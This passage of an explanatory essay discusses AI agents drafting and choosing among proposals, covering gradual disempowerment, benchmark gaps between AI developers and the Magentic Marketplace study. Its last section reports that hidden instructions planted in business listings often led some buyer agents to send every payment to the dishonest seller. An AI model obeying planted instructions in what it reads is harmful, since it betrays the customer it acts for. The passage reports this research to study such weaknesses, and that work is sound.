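Another critic argued that a group of well-behaved parts can still behave badly as a whole, as a corporation full of decent people sometimes does, and that designers could give time limits, a budget and readable plans to a single agent as well. Drexler himself expects that dangerous agents could still emerge alongside open agencies, and that stopping them may require human coordination that is hard to achieve.

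### When the choosers compete

One supporter of Drexler's proposal liked it out of concern that people might gradually lose their influence to powerful AI agents, even well-aligned ones. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop a version of this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people influence companies and governments partly by voting and spending, and partly because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do the work, the second source of influence disappears and the first weakens.

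Competition also puts pressure on the companies choosing among drafts. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to companies that let AI systems decide. Suppose a company gains 15 units on each purchasing plan by having people compare several drafts but loses 5 units from the delay, so comparing is worthwhile. If its competitors start deciding within minutes and the delay now loses it orders worth 25 units, it does better to accept the first adequate draft. The drafter then keeps the extra 15 units, even though it has as many rivals as before.

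A city council probably feels this pressure less than a company does, since it sets one budget a year and residents can't easily switch to another city. But Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slower process that resembles the council's loss of staff. Once people expect AI to take over a task, employers and workers invest less in learning to do it, which makes the switch to AI more likely. Politicians might still make the formal decisions but rely on AI systems to recommend laws, draft them and explain existing ones. Any human review of the systems' work might also depend on AI.

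Selection-motivated competition also depends on customers having money, because that is what developers compete for. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century. If AI systems took over most jobs and governments did not redistribute the income, human customers would have less to spend, and developers would gain less from being chosen by them.

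*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one. It notes that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. The assumption matters to the council because a pause of several years would give the city time to hire and train budget staff again. The pressure on companies also depends on the size of the rent. If a lone drafter or a careless choice cost a company 40 units per plan instead of 15, waiting for people would be worthwhile even at a cost of 25.

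### How far ahead is the best system?

Under the second-best rule, the council gets about what the best drafter from a rival developer could offer.

The gap between developers looks large on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 also scores about 21%, but it would not put competitive pressure on Fable.

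The gaps are much smaller on other tests. The next table adds three results that Franzen reports from Anthropic's launch comparison, and one from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 professional tasks from 55 kinds of business.

| Test | Leader | Best from another developer | Rival's score as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5.2, 41.3% | GPT-6 Astra, about 21% | 51% |
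| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | Claude Fable 5.2, 49.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 42.8% | 87% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | Claude Fable 5.2, 69.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 65.5% | 94% |
| Business automation | Gemini 4 Carbon, 53.9% | Claude Fable 5.2, 51.4% | 95% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Gemini 4 Carbon, 45.9% | Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, both 43.4% | 95% |

If scores measured surplus, a chooser would get about half of what the leader could create on freelance projects and about 95% on the last two tests. On Agents' Last Exam, the gap between first and second place is three tasks. Scores are only a rough guide to surplus, though, since a draft that fails a test may still be useful. The models also ran at different effort settings. On FrontierCode, for instance, Fable's was higher than Carbon's.

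Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on freelance work has grown in percentage points but shrunk in relative terms. Earlier in 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Since then, OpenAI's best score has risen from 40% of Anthropic's to 51%, while the difference has grown from 9.5 percentage points to about 20. If each point were worth one unit, the chooser would now get 21 units instead of 6.3, and the leader's rent would also have doubled. These figures predate OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have narrowed the gap.

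Which developer leads depends on the kind of work. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra topped the research group Epoch AI's overall index with 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra was ahead in mathematics and behind in software. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, late November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks from 11 fields but found it weak at software engineering. A council would need to know which systems are good at budgets, and an overall ranking doesn't show that.

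Whether the chooser agrees on a price before or after seeing the work also matters. Suppose a successful freelance project is worth 100 units to a client and a failed one is worth nothing. If the client asks for bids before seeing any work, the better system's work has an expected value of 41 units and the weaker one's 21, so the client gets about 21. If the client negotiates after seeing the finished work, it has two bidders only when both systems succeed. If their successes were independent, that would happen 9% of the time, and the client would get about 9 units on average. If the weaker system succeeded only on projects where the better one also did, the client would again get 21.

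The leading AI system's strongest rival may be a human. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Suppose the leading system could write a budget worth 90 units and its closest AI rival could write one worth 45, while a human consultant could write one worth 100 but would need 40 units to cover costs. The consultant could then offer the council 60, which the leading system would have to match. If nobody trained as a budget consultant any more, the council would get only 45. By this reasoning, the loss of human skills that Kulveit and colleagues predict would hurt the council even if it never hired the consultant.

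Some of the best systems are also unavailable to most choosers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon only to a limited group, beginning with selected cybersecurity defenders. Carbon led in business automation, but a council outside that group couldn't use it.

Developers seem to compete on price. According to Franzen, Anthropic cut the price of its top models by 20% with this release, which made them 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, although they led most of the tests in Anthropic's comparison. Even at a low price, the draft may not favour the council.

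### Letting an AI agent choose

A chooser without time to compare drafts might have an AI agent do that too. This could address the worry that humans decide slowly, since an agent can read three long budgets in minutes. But a chooser that compares drafts badly, whether a person or a machine, lets the proposers recover rent they had lost to competition.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in this role. In a simulated market, AI agents acting for customers bought from AI agents acting for restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase was worth about twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The customers' agents had to search for businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay for one.

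When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But most agents also took the first offer they received, and the third almost never won. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the first offer every time in some conditions. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but the first offer still won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

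The 100-unit game shows how much the customer could lose from this. Suppose three proposers don't know whose offer will arrive first, and an agent takes the first offer without comparing 40% of the time and otherwise compares properly. The agent would pick the first of three equal offers 60% of the time. As with the two long contracts, a better offer makes no difference when the agent doesn't compare, so the customer would get only 60 units. If the agent always took the first offer, the customer would get none of the surplus, even with three proposers.

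Proposers could also try to answer first. As Bansal and colleagues point out, a business would then gain more by answering faster than by improving its offer. Proposers would spend money on speed that might otherwise have gone to the customer.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but this did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents that contacted more unsuitable businesses received more poor offers early on and then accepted one of them.

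In the same study, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often when they saw three identical businesses in a list. The bias arose when offers arrived one after another. A council could therefore reduce it by collecting all drafts by a deadline and showing them to its agent together. A short list of strong drafts would also work better than a long list, although whoever draws up the list would control which drafts the agent sees.

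Proposers can also write their drafts to sway the agent rather than the council. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses add fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may choose more carefully, but proposers can also use newer models to write their drafts.

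In these tests, customers lost money because their agents made mistakes. The agents had no reason to prefer one business over another. A council's agent might have a reason to prefer one draft if its developer also built the system that wrote that draft. Bansal and colleagues recommend that agents assist with high-stakes purchases but leave the decision to people. For a budget, the agent could list the differences between the drafts, with page numbers, so that councillors could check the important ones before voting.
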